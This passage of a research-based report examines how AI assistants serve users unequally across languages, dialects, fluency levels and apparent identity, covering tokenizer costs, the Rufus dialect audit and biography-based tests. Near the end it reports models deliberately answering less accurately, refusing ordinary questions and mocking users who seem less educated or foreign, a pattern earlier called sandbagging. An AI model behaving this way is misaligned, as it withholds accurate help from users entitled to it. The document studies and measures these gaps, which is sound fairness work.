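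In *LOWAGENT*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on six working websites, including a government services portal and a railway ticket office. Each site's code and data were the same in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic, and native speakers reviewed the machine translations. Amharic is related to Tigrinya and uses the same script. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed, for six of the eight models tested.

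| Model | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4 | 82.7 | 84.9 | 82.4 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 68.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6 | 72.4 | 74.7 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (open) | 64.2 | 49.8 | 53.8 | 49.1 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (open) | 40.9 | 24.9 | 29.3 | 28.2 | 6.4 |
| Gemma3-4B (open) | 12.7 | 10.9 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

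The three closed models have similar completion rates in English, but in Amharic Gemini's rate is about 10 points higher than either GPT model's. A small gap in points can still be a large relative loss. Gemma3-4B, in the last row, drops only 6.7 points in Amharic, less than Gemini does, but its English rate is only 12.7%, so it loses more than half of its successes.

### Whether the gap is closing

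Newer models generally have smaller gaps between languages. Burkert and colleagues compared 53 models released between May 2024 and June 2026. Over that period, average translation scores for the ten languages with the least digital text rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while scores for the best-resourced languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The gap shrank by about 31 percent, from 0.49 to 0.34.

Part of that narrowing could be a ceiling effect. Once a model does nearly everything right in English, its English score has little room to rise, so any progress in other languages narrows the gap. One way to test for this is to compare how far scores fall short of perfect. At the start of the period, the shortfall in translation was 0.67 for the poorly resourced languages and 0.18 for the best-resourced ones, a ratio of 3.7. By the end, the shortfalls were 0.49 and 0.15, a ratio of 3.3. Measured this way,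 the gap still narrowed, but only by about 12 percent.

Burkert and colleagues had already tried to limit ceiling effects by using only the 50 sentences, out of 100, that were hardest for four strong models. However, the trend compares different models rather than following any one of them, and its starting point is uncertain because few of the models date from before 2025.

The ceiling is much more obvious in Han and colleagues' mathematics results. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 99.2 percent in English, or 2 wrong answers out of 250, and 96.4 percent in the lower-resource languages, or 9 wrong. The scores are only 2.8 points apart, but speakers of those languages get four and a half times as many wrong answers. The science results look more like real parity, at 86.5 percent in English and 86.1 in the lower-resource languages. The questions were originally in Indonesian, so English did not have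 the advantage of being the source language. However, the science test may also have a ceiling, at a lower score. All five closed models scored between 84.9 and 86.5 percent in English, possibly because the remaining questions are flawed or too hard for any of them.

Reading comprehension leaves more room for improvement. The gap between English and the lower-resource languages on this task was 7.7 points for Gemini-3-Flash and 6.2 for the later Gemini-3.7-Flash. This narrowing is small but fairly convincing, because it happened even though the newer model also did slightly better in English.

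Newer models don't always narrow the gap, though. In the table above, GPT-6 Luna scored 4 to 8 points lower than the older GPT-5.6 Luna in Bengali, Hindi and Urdu, compared with 1.7 points lower in English. Larger models don't reliably narrow it either. Caciolai and colleagues tested four sizes of the open model Qwen-3.5 and found that the gap grew from 8.1 points in the smallest to 12.7 in the largest. This is partly because the smallest model solved few tasks in any language, about 18 percent in English and 10 percent in other languages, which left less room for a gap. The largest solved about 32 and 19 percent. As a share of English performance, the gap shrank slightly, from about 45 percent to 40.

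An investigator should report both the accuracy gap in percentage points, which shows how many more users get a wrong answer, and the ratio of error rates, which shows how much riskier it is to rely on the model in one language than in another.

### Why some languages take more tokens

Even a model with no accuracy gap can be more expensive to use in some languages because of the way its tokenizer splits text. Most developers build tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. A program starts with a large sample of text broken into bytes, the small units in which computers store characters. It finds the most frequent pair of neighboring pieces, joins them into a new piece and adds that piece to a list. In English, "t" and "h" soon become "th", and a later round joins "th" and "e". The program repeats this until the list is full, often at more than 100,000 pieces. The tokenizer then splits new text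 by applying the same joins in the same order.

If most of the sample is English, most of the list will be English too. Tigrinya has a further disadvantage because a computer stores an English letter as one byte and a character of the Tigrinya script as three. The program needs two joins to produce one character, and many more to produce a word. In a sample with little Tigrinya, few of those joins are common enough to make the list, so the tokenizer leaves Tigrinya words in fragments.

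A language's script only partly explains its token premium, the number of tokens it needs relative to English for the same text. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) compared tokenizers on 120 short pieces of help for beginning programmers. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the premium was 2.37 for Yoruba and 1.56 for Bengali, even though Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet. Yoruba's tone marks and dotted letters may be too rare in the tokenizer's training sample to have their own tokens.

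### What a token premium costs

Suppose a benefits adviser runs a chatbot. For each question in English, it reads 4,000 tokens (the rules, earlier messages and the question itself) and writes a 500-token answer. The provider charges $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The model writes 50 tokens a second and can hold 128,000 tokens at once. The table shows what happens in Bengali with two of the premiums that Roy and colleagues measured, assuming the models are otherwise the same.

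| | English | Bengali, GPT-4o tokenizer | Bengali, Mistral-7B tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token premium | 1 | 1.56 | 4.44 |
| Tokens per question and answer | 4,500 | 7,020 | 19,980 |
| Cost of 1,000 answers | $15.00 | $23.40 | $66.60 |
| Seconds to write an answer | 10 | 16 | 44 |
| Room for text, in English tokens | 128,000 | 82,000 | 29,000 |

For one person asking one question, the extra cost is under a cent with the first tokenizer. It matters more to an organization that answers questions all day, and gives it a financial reason not to offer Bengali. The lost space in the context window affects users directly, because the chatbot will drop earlier messages or leave out part of the rules sooner. Running a free model on your own computer avoids the bill but not the delay or the lost space. The two open tokenizers that Roy and colleagues tested also had much higher premiums for Bengali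 than GPT-4o's did.

Long conversations can widen the price gap. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, simulated an agent that, like many, sends its whole history back to the model at every turn. Google's price for Gemini 3.1 Pro was $2 per million tokens for requests of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. The French conversation used 1.41 times as many tokens as the English one, so it reached the higher rate at turn 29 rather than turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one. The cumulative extra cost of French rose from 41 percent to a peak of 112 percent, then fell to 51 percent by turn 80. These figures would be lower with providers that charge less for repeated text.

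### Premiums since 2023

*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as English for the same content. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia et al., 2023) showed how the extra tokens raised the bills of people using commercial models, and found that the languages that tokenizers split most finely also tended to get worse results.

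Tokenizers have improved since then, but unevenly. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which exists in hundreds of languages. Câmara founded a company that builds language models, but the texts and tokenizers are public, so anyone can repeat the count. The table compares premiums for two OpenAI tokenizers.

| Language | 2023 tokenizer | 2024 tokenizer |
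|---|---|---|
| French | 1.58 | 1.32 |
| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 |
| Bengali | 6.11 | 1.69 |
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.42 |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 |

Hindi and Bengali, which have hundreds of millions of speakers, went from very expensive to moderately expensive. Amharic was the most expensive of the 31 languages in both 2023 and 2024. The exact figures depend on the text. Roy and colleagues got a lower premium for Yoruba with the same 2024 tokenizer, perhaps partly because their programming examples kept technical terms in English.

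Serval measured seven tokenizers from models widely used in 2026, using professional translations of 1,997 sentences of English news. French needed 31 to 58 percent more tokens than English. On the six tokenizers that Serval could run on all 124 translations, the median translation needed between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many tokens as the English. For some languages, the number of tokens varied widely between providers. Khmer needed 2.43 times as many tokens as English with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer and 14.32 times as many with Mistral's Tekken. Burkert and colleagues also found that the same Khmer text could need about six times as many tokens with one provider as with another.

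A premium compares languages within one tokenizer, so it can't show which provider is cheapest. Serval found that Claude's newest tokenizer split the English sentences into 84,000 tokens, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 for the other tokenizers. A Claude token therefore covers less text in any language. To compare prices, a buyer can send the same document to each provider and compare the total charges.

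Investigators should also check whether a study counts tokens for the same content or for the same number of characters. Burkert and colleagues compared equal numbers of characters and found that Tigrinya cost 3.4 times as much as English with Google's tokenizer. But one Tigrinya character usually stands for a whole syllable, so Tigrinya needs fewer characters than English to express the same thing, and the premium for the same content is probably lower.

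Part of a language's premium comes from the language itself rather than the tokenizer. The French news translations had 18 percent more characters than the English originals, so French would have cost 18 percent more even if the tokenizer had used the same number of tokens per character in both languages. Tekken used 11 percent more tokens per character in French, which brought the total premium to 1.31.

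To see how much of the rest a developer could remove, Serval trained small tokenizers on different mixtures of French and English. The premium was about 1.8 with no French in the sample and fell to 1.17 with 25 percent French. Raising the share to 75 percent cut French token counts by only another 2.3 percent and raised English counts by 3.8 percent. At the extreme, French needed fewer tokens than English, but mostly because the tokenizer had become so inefficient at encoding English. This is a small case of leveling down, and it shows that a low premium alone doesn't prove that anyone gets a better price.

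Serval then built a larger prototype at the company Baracoda, with a vocabulary the same size as Tekken's. On texts not used in its design, it needed 11.5 percent fewer tokens than Tekken for French and 3.7 percent fewer for English. But it needed 30 percent more for Spanish and 38 percent more for German, because a vocabulary of fixed size has to leave some tokens out. Nobody has yet trained a language model with this tokenizer, so its effect on the quality of answers is unknown.

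### Whether more tokens lead to worse answers

Languages that take more tokens per word also tend to get less accurate answers. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, tested ten models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages and five subjects. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, accuracy fell as the average number of tokens per word rose. The relationship was statistically significant in 24 of them, and in 12 after correcting for the number of tests. In those 12, each extra token per word went with accuracy 8 to 18.5 points lower.

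The 50-out-of-50 result is weaker than it looks. All 50 combinations use the same few languages, so if one language has many tokens per word and scores low for some unrelated reason, it pulls every line in the same direction. In 14 combinations, tokens per word explained less than a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

Tokens per word is also a questionable measure of how efficiently a tokenizer handles a language. A single Swahili verb can include the subject, tense and object, which English expresses in several words. A Swahili word may therefore take more tokens even if the whole message takes only slightly more. Lundin and colleagues describe Amharic as intermediate by this measure, but in Câmara's count, which compares the same content across languages, Amharic took more tokens than any other language on five of six widely used tokenizers.

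The main difficulty is that scarce data could cause both high token counts and low accuracy. When a language rarely appears in training text, the tokenizer splits its words into more tokens, and the model has less text to learn from. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations. da Silva and Eicher tested several possible explanations for their comprehension gap and found no conclusive link with tokens per word. The most consistent predictor was the amount of digital resources in a language. But with only about 16 languages, they could easily have missed a modest effect of tokenization.

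A better test would train the same model on the same text with different tokenizers. Lundin and colleagues cite one such experiment, by Ali and colleagues (2024), which found that the choice of tokenizer can affect a model's results in European languages. So tokenization probably reduces accuracy somewhat on its own. But the evidence from African languages is just as consistent with scarce data causing most of the loss. If so, a better tokenizer would cut users' bills without making the answers much more accurate.

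### Whether twice the tokens means four times the training cost

Lundin and colleagues also claim that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost of training. They base this on attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with the others in the same stretch of text. Twice as many tokens make four times as many pairs. But most of a large model's computation happens outside attention and grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. The cost of processing a stretch of n tokens is roughly

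cost = a × n + b × n²

where the second term is attention. If attention accounts for a share s of the original cost, doubling the length multiplies the total by 2 + 2s. The result is 4 only if attention does all the work.

Lundin and colleagues apply their rule to Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024, and estimate that training it in a language that needed twice as many tokens would cost $420 million instead of $105 million. Meta trained the model mostly on stretches of 8,192 tokens. The model's published dimensions imply that attention takes at most about 8 percent of the computation at that length. Doubling the length of each stretch to hold the same content would therefore multiply the training cost by about 2.15, to roughly $226 million.

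Even that is probably too high, because developers normally cut their training text into stretches of a fixed length. Twice as many tokens then make twice as many stretches, each at the same cost, so the total only doubles, to $210 million. The appendix to *The Token Tax* doubles the size of the whole corpus, from one million tokens to two million, and then squares the increase, as if the model compared every token in the corpus with every other. The paper correctly assumes that the price of using a model only doubles when the number of tokens doubles.

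## Measuring the gap between people who write the same language differently

Two people who write to an assistant in English may get answers of different quality, because their English varies with where they grew up, how they learned it and how carefully they type. Testing for this avoids translation, a large source of error in comparisons between languages. But dialect text often differs from a standard version in other ways, such as spelling, politeness and length. An investigator who doesn't separate these differences can't tell which one caused a worse answer.

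### How to audit a chatbot for dialect

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) set out a five-step auditing procedure in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* and tried it on Rufus, then Amazon's shopping assistant. Outsiders can follow the procedure because it needs only an ordinary user's access.

The first two steps are to choose a chatbot and collect questions that real users ask it. Harvey and colleagues used 30 questions that Amazon had suggested to shoppers or reported them asking. Twenty-one were general, such as what to consider when buying headphones. Six were about a particular product, such as whether a jacket was machine washable, and three were about the shopper's own orders.

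The third step is to rewrite each question. Harvey and colleagues used Multi-VALUE, a program that changes standard American English using grammatical rules that linguists have documented for other varieties. They produced versions in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English and kept the original as a sixth. They advise against having a language model write the dialect, because models tend to exaggerate its features. They then made all six versions less formal in stages, first removing capital letters, then removing punctuation, and finally adding typos. This produced 720 prompts (30 questions × 6 versions × 4 levels of formality). Since the standard version went through the same stages, an investigator can compare dialect and standard questions that both contain typos.

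In the fourth step, Harvey and colleagues typed the prompts into Amazon's phone app from a new account and cleared the chat history after each one. Rufus consistently gave the same answer to a repeated prompt, so they entered each prompt only once. An investigator testing a chatbot whose answers vary would have to repeat the prompts.

The last step is to score the answers. An answer counted as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked some information. It counted as incorrect if it contained a factual error or, for a question about a product, failed to point to the relevant text on the product's page. In one case Rufus misread a misspelling of "OLED TVs" and described the charm of "Olde TVs". Scoring the two separately is useful because a request to rephrase delays the shopper, while a wrong answer may go unnoticed. The measures also have to suit the task, since withholding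 an answer is a failure in a shopping assistant but may be correct in a tutor that is supposed to let students work things out.

Typing 720 prompts into Rufus by hand was slow, so Harvey and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini instructions posted online as Rufus's own and sent this copy 1,620 prompts automatically. On identical prompts, the copy and the real Rufus matched more than 90 percent of the time on whether the response was unsure. That figure is weaker evidence that the two behave alike if both were rarely unsure enough to ask for clarification, since they would then match on most prompts anyway. The copy also had no access to Amazon's product pages, so nobody could check whether its answers were correct.

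### What the audit of Rufus found

Rufus gave incorrect answers significantly more often to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to prompts in standard American English, and it was unsure significantly more often for Indian and Singaporean English. Typos widened the gaps. When both versions of a prompt contained typos, Rufus still made significantly more errors in Singaporean English than in standard English.

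Harvey and colleagues reported no significant difference for Appalachian or Chicano English. The Chicano English result is weak evidence that the models serve its speakers equally well, because the program has few rules for that dialect and left many questions unchanged.

The clearest pattern involved the verb "to be", which speakers of African American English and Singaporean English can leave out of some sentences. When asked about a particular product, Rufus gave wrong answers to 6 of the 108 prompts that kept the verb (6 percent). When the verb was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus searched for other products instead of answering in 25 of 36 cases (69 percent).

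Those 36 prompts provide less evidence than 36 unrelated questions would. The 144 prompts in the two groups are six product questions, each written in six varieties at four levels of formality, so the 36 without the verb probably come from only nine rewritten questions, each typed in four ways. The difference is still too large to attribute to chance, but the 69 percent is approximate.

Rufus may have treated the shortened question as a search, since a shopper might type "jacket machine washable" into a search box. If so, people who write standard English in clipped phrases would have the same problem, and an investigator could check by testing such phrases. Speakers of the two dialects would still run into it more often, because leaving out the verb is ordinary grammar in those dialects.

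*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, an Apple study, also points to a few grammatical rules. It rewrote multiple-choice questions in several dialects and found accuracy losses of up to 20 percent. Three rules explained most of the loss: leaving out "to be", using "y'all", and using "it" where standard English has "there", as in "it's a store on the corner". If a few rules cause most of the loss, developers have a short list to fix. But fixing the missing "to be" would not have been enough for Rufus, which also made significantly more errors in Indian English, where speakers usually keep the verb.

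Since the audit, Amazon has merged Rufus's shopping functions with its Alexa+ assistant, as Hesse (2026) reported in *Alexa für Shopping* when the combined service reached Germany and Austria. The combined service had more than 400 million users in a year, according to Constantin (2026) in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*. Researchers would have to run the audit again to learn how it treats dialect today, and Harvey and colleagues have published their code for rewriting the prompts.

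### When a dialect effect is really something else

Harvey and colleagues wrote new prompts partly because they distrusted an existing collection that pairs tweets in African American English with standard versions written by paid online workers. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues used that collection in a 2024 study of how models judge the tweets' writers. According to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*, models gave speakers of the dialect lower-prestige jobs and, in hypothetical criminal cases, convicted them and sentenced them to death more often.

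The paired tweets differ in more than dialect. Workers were told to spell out acronyms, correct punctuation and remove emoticons, all of which make a text more formal. They were also told to keep most swear words, but many took them out. Harvey and colleagues searched for common swear words and found more of them in the original tweet than in its standard version over 10 percent of the time. Language models tend to respond more harshly to harsh text, so some of what looks like a reaction to dialect could be a reaction to swearing.

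Suppose an assistant gets 5 percent of questions wrong in polished standard English, 11 percent in casual standard English and 14 percent in casual African American English. Comparing the polished and dialect versions gives a gap of 9 percentage points, but 6 of those come from casual writing and only 3 from dialect. The full gap still affects people who write casually in the dialect, but a developer who blamed dialect for all of it would try to fix the smaller cause.

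This criticism shows that these pairs cannot measure the size of the bias against the dialect, though Hofmann and colleagues may still be right about the bias itself. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing the dialect tweets with ordinary tweets by other people, which are probably about as informal. In their own audit, they avoid the problem by giving every version of a question the same capitals, punctuation and typos.

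### People who are still learning English

Learners' English is harder to study than dialect because it has no fixed grammar and mixes several kinds of difficulty. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tried to separate them with a dataset called FABLE. They collected real requests for help with writing, such as drafting an email or a story. A language model then translated the Chinese requests into English at chosen levels of skill, from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent), on five dimensions taken from a scale for grading learners' essays:

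- content, meaning relevance and development of ideas
- organization
- vocabulary
- language use, which is mainly grammar
- mechanics, such as spelling and punctuation

The result was 190,911 English prompts. Zhou and colleagues sent 5,000 of them to 34 open models. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 5 against a good translation of the original request instead of the flawed prompt, so the grade reflected whether the answer met the user's actual need.

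Each one-point rise in a dimension was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better. Zhou and colleagues left organization out of this analysis because it correlated too closely with the other four dimensions. They estimate that making a model ten times larger adds about 0.21 points, so a one-point rise in one dimension corresponds to between a fifth and two-thirds of that gain.

Because the effects add up, a person who writes one level lower on all four dimensions would lose between 0.26 and 0.46 points if the four estimates range from 0.04 to 0.14. On this scale 3 means average and 4 means good, so the loss is at most about half the difference between them. This is a modest disadvantage in any one answer, but it would recur every time that person used the assistant.

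The models generally did not copy spelling and grammatical errors into their answers, but prompts with weak organization or limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weakness. This would be a problem for people who use an assistant because they find it hard to organize a letter in English. The evidence for this pattern is weaker, however, because it comes from three models instead of 34 and the analysis did not adjust for the kind of text requested. Some of the answers may have used simple words because the request called for them, as a request for a bedtime story would.

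Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes matter less than vocabulary and the higher-level qualities of a prompt, but their results only partly support this. Mechanics had one of the two largest effects on answer quality, well ahead of vocabulary. Models can evidently avoid repeating a user's misspellings and still give a worse answer because of them, perhaps by misinterpreting the request.

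Content, which had the other large effect, is a questionable measure of fluency. The instructions for the lowest level specified ideas that were "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate". Such a prompt may leave out what the user wanted, which no assistant could supply. Two checks are somewhat reassuring. People who compared 100 translations with the originals gave them 4.13 out of 5 for preserving meaning, and translations at lower content levels did not score worse. Zhou and colleagues also compared pairs of requests with similar meanings. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better answers, but organization made almost no difference and better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers.

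Models also did most of the writing and grading, which limits what can be concluded from the figures. The answer grader's scores correlated at 0.55 with the average of two people's scores on 100 answers. The fluency grader did a little worse, at 0.47, when Zhou and colleagues tested it on essays by learners of known ability. Random errors in the fluency scores probably make the total effect look smaller than it is. Because a prompt that is weak in one dimension is usually weak in others, these errors may also cause the effect to be attributed to the wrong dimension. A model produced all the learners' English from Chinese originals, so nobody knows how closely it resembles what learners type, particularly those whose first language isn't Chinese.

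FABLE is therefore fairly good evidence that these models give worse answers to less fluent requests, but it doesn't show clearly which aspect of fluency is responsible. It also covers only the first answer in a conversation. Users can ask again, but doing so takes extra time and effort.

### Assistants that act on email

In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to test whether wording affects assistants that search a mailbox or carry out tasks. EnronQA has 400 questions about a person's old emails. ToolTalk has 50 conversations in which an agent must take every required action and no wrong ones. WorkBench has 90 email tasks, and an agent succeeds only if it leaves the mailbox and other records exactly as they should be.

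They rewrote the requests in four varieties of English with the program Harvey and colleagues used, and in several styles with a language model. The table shows GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate with the original wording, followed by the change in percentage points for some of the rewrites.

| Wording | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (percent) | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
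| Singaporean English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Black South African English | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | −9.3 | −4.1 |
| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |

Seven of the twelve dialect losses are statistically significant when tested individually, and chance alone would produce fewer than one. Accuracy on EnronQA fell for all four varieties, so a small loss there is well supported. The individual figures are much less certain. Chen and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, and a strict correction for all twelve would leave only the Indian English loss on EnronQA clearly significant, with the Indian English loss on ToolTalk borderline. Because the ToolTalk test used only 50 conversations, that loss could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 25 points. Shortening the requests, which was meant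 to be harmless, lowered the ToolTalk score by 9.0 points, about as much as Singaporean English did.

The dialect figures are also a deliberate worst case. The program applied every rule it could, at the highest density, and few people write like that. The losses depend on the model too. Black South African English did not change GPT-5.6 Terra's score on ToolTalk but lowered the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's by 18 points. Kimi-K2.6 had no significant dialect losses on either of the benchmarks it was tested on.

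Dialect caused problems mostly after the search. On EnronQA, the four varieties together lowered accuracy by 3.0 points but lowered the chance of finding the right email by only 0.9 points. In most of the extra failures, the model probably had the right email and still answered incorrectly, so a better search engine would not help much.

On the two benchmarks that require the agent to act, indirect and formal wording usually lower performance more than dialect does. An indirect request implies what the user wants, for example "I can't remember when the budget meeting is" instead of "When is the budget meeting?" A formal request often moves the main verb into a subordinate clause, as in "I would be grateful if you could delete this message." The share of WorkBench tasks in which the agent did nothing rose from 0.4 to 12.2 percent when requests were formal. This failure is easy to overlook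 because the agent does no damage and the user may not check whether it did the work.

Chen and colleagues compared wordings but did not study who uses them, so their style results are not yet evidence of a service gap between groups of users. People who learned English at school, or who grew up where blunt requests are rude, may well write more formally or indirectly than others. If so, an audit that tests only grammar would miss much of their disadvantage.

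### Artificial dialect and recorded speech

A program or a language model produced the varied wordings in the Rufus audit, FABLE and the email tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) instead used 100 five-turn excerpts from recorded interviews with speakers of African American English. Speakers often shift toward standard English with strangers, so the study used only interviews in which the interviewer was also African American and knew the speaker well.

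De Timmerman and colleagues asked models whether an excerpt contained each of five grammatical features, including a missing "to be" and the "be" that marks a habit, as in "he be walking to school". They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of features a model finds with the share of its reports that are right, so a perfect score is 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at most 0.91 when it reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, it and GPT-4.1 mini scored between 0.62 and 0.69. With the standard instructions, the models missed few real features but often reported ones that weren't there. These are small models from 2025, so current ones may do better.

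In the other test, the models wrote the next turn of the conversation. At least one of the five features appeared in 5 to 7.5 percent of the models' turns, compared with 14 percent of the speakers' own. De Timmerman and colleagues suspect that training causes the gap, because other researchers have found that reward models give lower scores to African American English. Some researchers are already trying to steer models away from silently correcting it.

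Neither test measures the quality of service. A model may interpret a question correctly without being able to label its grammar, and using less dialect than the speaker is not clearly a fault. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African American English rated chatbots lower the more dialect the chatbots used. De Timmerman and colleagues also had no speakers of the dialect available to judge which of the models' turns were more natural, and used one linguist instead. When the linguist had a preference, it was for the longer turn 72 percent of the time, so length may have influenced the judgments.

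The recordings are more useful for checking how realistic artificial dialect is. The linguist marked the five features 106 times in 500 turns, so at least 394 turns contained none of them. Real speakers use these features much less often than a program set to maximum density does, which supports Chen and colleagues' description of their test as a worst case.

The true losses could still be larger than those measured. De Timmerman and colleagues also cite Lin and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning problems rewritten by people in African American English lowered models' performance considerably more than the same problems with dialect grammar added by rule. This may be because people also change vocabulary and phrasing, which the rules mostly leave alone. Another possibility is that they wrote less formally, which would be the same fault that Harvey and colleagues found in the paired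 tweets. Researchers could test this by asking the same people to rewrite the problems in casual standard English too.

A paired test using artificial dialect can show that a particular feature of a request causes worse answers. As Harvey and colleagues point out, this is evidence of bias against text written in a dialect, but showing bias against the dialect's speakers requires text from real speakers. Recorded speech shows which features people use and how often, but it has no matching standard version, so it can't show what caused a bad answer. People may also type to a shopping assistant quite differently from how they talk to a friend.

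Estimating a real service gap takes both kinds of evidence. For Rufus, leaving out "to be" raised the error rate on product questions from 6 to 69 percent, a difference of 63 points. The extra errors that a group of users would see from this one feature are roughly

extra errors = share of product questions without the verb × 63 points

The group's error rate rises by about 6 points if it leaves out the verb in 10 percent of its product questions, but by less than 1 point if it does so in 1 percent. A test of a few hundred real questions would probably miss the smaller rise. The interviews can't show how often the group leaves out the verb in product questions, because few of their turns resemble one. Harvey and colleagues think it is best for speakers to write the prompts themselves, and suggest comparing the results of such an audit with those from artificial text.

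## Testing whether the model answers differently because of who the user seems to be

An assistant can answer the same message differently depending on the sender's name, self-description or notes from earlier chats. A paired test checks for this by changing only the information about the sender. Two 2024 studies that used such tests seem to disagree. One found that models answered less accurately when the user appeared to have little schooling or weak English. The other replayed real ChatGPT requests under different names and found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race.

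### Biographies before exam questions

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small open model Llama 3 8B by putting a short first-person biography before each multiple-choice question. In one biography, the user is Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate. In another, the user is Alexei, who had little schooling in his small Russian village and spends his days fishing and repairing old cars. The models answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They also answered the same questions with no biography, as a baseline.

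Ethan Perez and colleagues had looked for a similar effect in 2022 and called it sandbagging. They compared only users who described themselves as very educated or very uneducated, used TruthfulQA alone, tested no publicly available model and reported no baseline.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate when given biographies of less-educated users or of non-native speakers than when given no biography. The SciQ results were weaker. Less schooling clearly lowered Claude's accuracy but not GPT-4's, and the evidence on English proficiency was only suggestive for Claude and Llama 3. The non-native speakers' biographies were also written in broken English, so those results combine the effects of the user's stated identity and fluency.

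Another experiment kept hobbies and other details the same and varied only schooling and country. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Biography | Claude, TruthfulQA | Claude, SciQ | GPT-4, SciQ | Llama 3, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| US, more schooling | 76.5 | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Iran, more schooling | 77.4 | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
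| US, less schooling | 74.1 | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iran, less schooling | 66.2 | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude's scores on SciQ show that the effects of user traits can compound. Compared with its score for an educated American user, Claude scored 2.4 points lower for an American with less schooling, slightly higher for an educated Iranian, and 24.8 points lower for an Iranian with less schooling. An audit that varied one trait at a time would have missed nearly all of the 24.8-point gap.

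Claude's refusals followed the same pattern. It declined to choose an answer to 3.61 percent of questions with no biography, 3.01 percent from less-educated Americans and 3.77 percent from educated foreigners, but 10.9 percent from less-educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2 percent of questions for every group.

Country alone had little effect on how well the models performed for highly educated users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed almost no significant differences between American, Iranian and Chinese biographies. Claude did worse for the Iranian users, but on TruthfulQA it did better for both Chinese users than with no biography, so it did not do worse for foreign users in general.

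Claude refused to give some users information that it gave to others. For example, it correctly told other users when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, but told a less-educated user that the question had nothing to do with fishing, cars or folk music. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found condescending or mocking language in about 44 percent of the responses they checked for less-educated users, compared with under 1 percent for highly educated users.

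A few of those responses may have another explanation. When asked about investing, Claude answered, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." It had probably taken the user's biography as a character to play. The user still gets no answer, but this confusion may be less likely when an assistant clearly labels a profile as information about the user.

The study's main weakness is that it used very few biographies. Asking a thousand questions gives a precise score for one biography but little evidence about less-educated people in general. Llama 3 scored 67.4 percent on SciQ with the educated American in the table, but 89.1 and 90.2 percent with two other educated Americans, whose biographies came from real students' web pages. Claude scored about 80 percent with two other less-educated Iranians, compared with 69.3 percent for the one in the table. The wording of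 a biography can evidently matter as much as the trait it is meant to convey. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their model-written biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results.

### Real requests under different names

Eloundou and colleagues started with 1.1 million requests from paying ChatGPT users and generated new answers as if the user had a different first name. They replayed only the first message of each chat, because a different answer could change what the user wrote next.

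In a comparison of answer quality, GPT-4o scored GPT-4o mini's answers to 100,000 random English requests on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and clarity, using a scale from 1 to 5. Average scores differed by less than 0.1 percent between women's and men's names and by at most 0.15 percent between racial groups. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The researchers also measured harmful stereotypes. GPT-4o read two answers to the same request without seeing the names and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype. Some pairs look stereotyped by chance, so they subtracted the rate at which the answers matched the stereotype in reverse. The net rate for gender was below 0.1 percent of random requests in every model. It was highest for requests to write a story, at over 2 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo and under 1 percent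 in the others. GPT-4o's judgments agreed well with people's on gender but less well on race.

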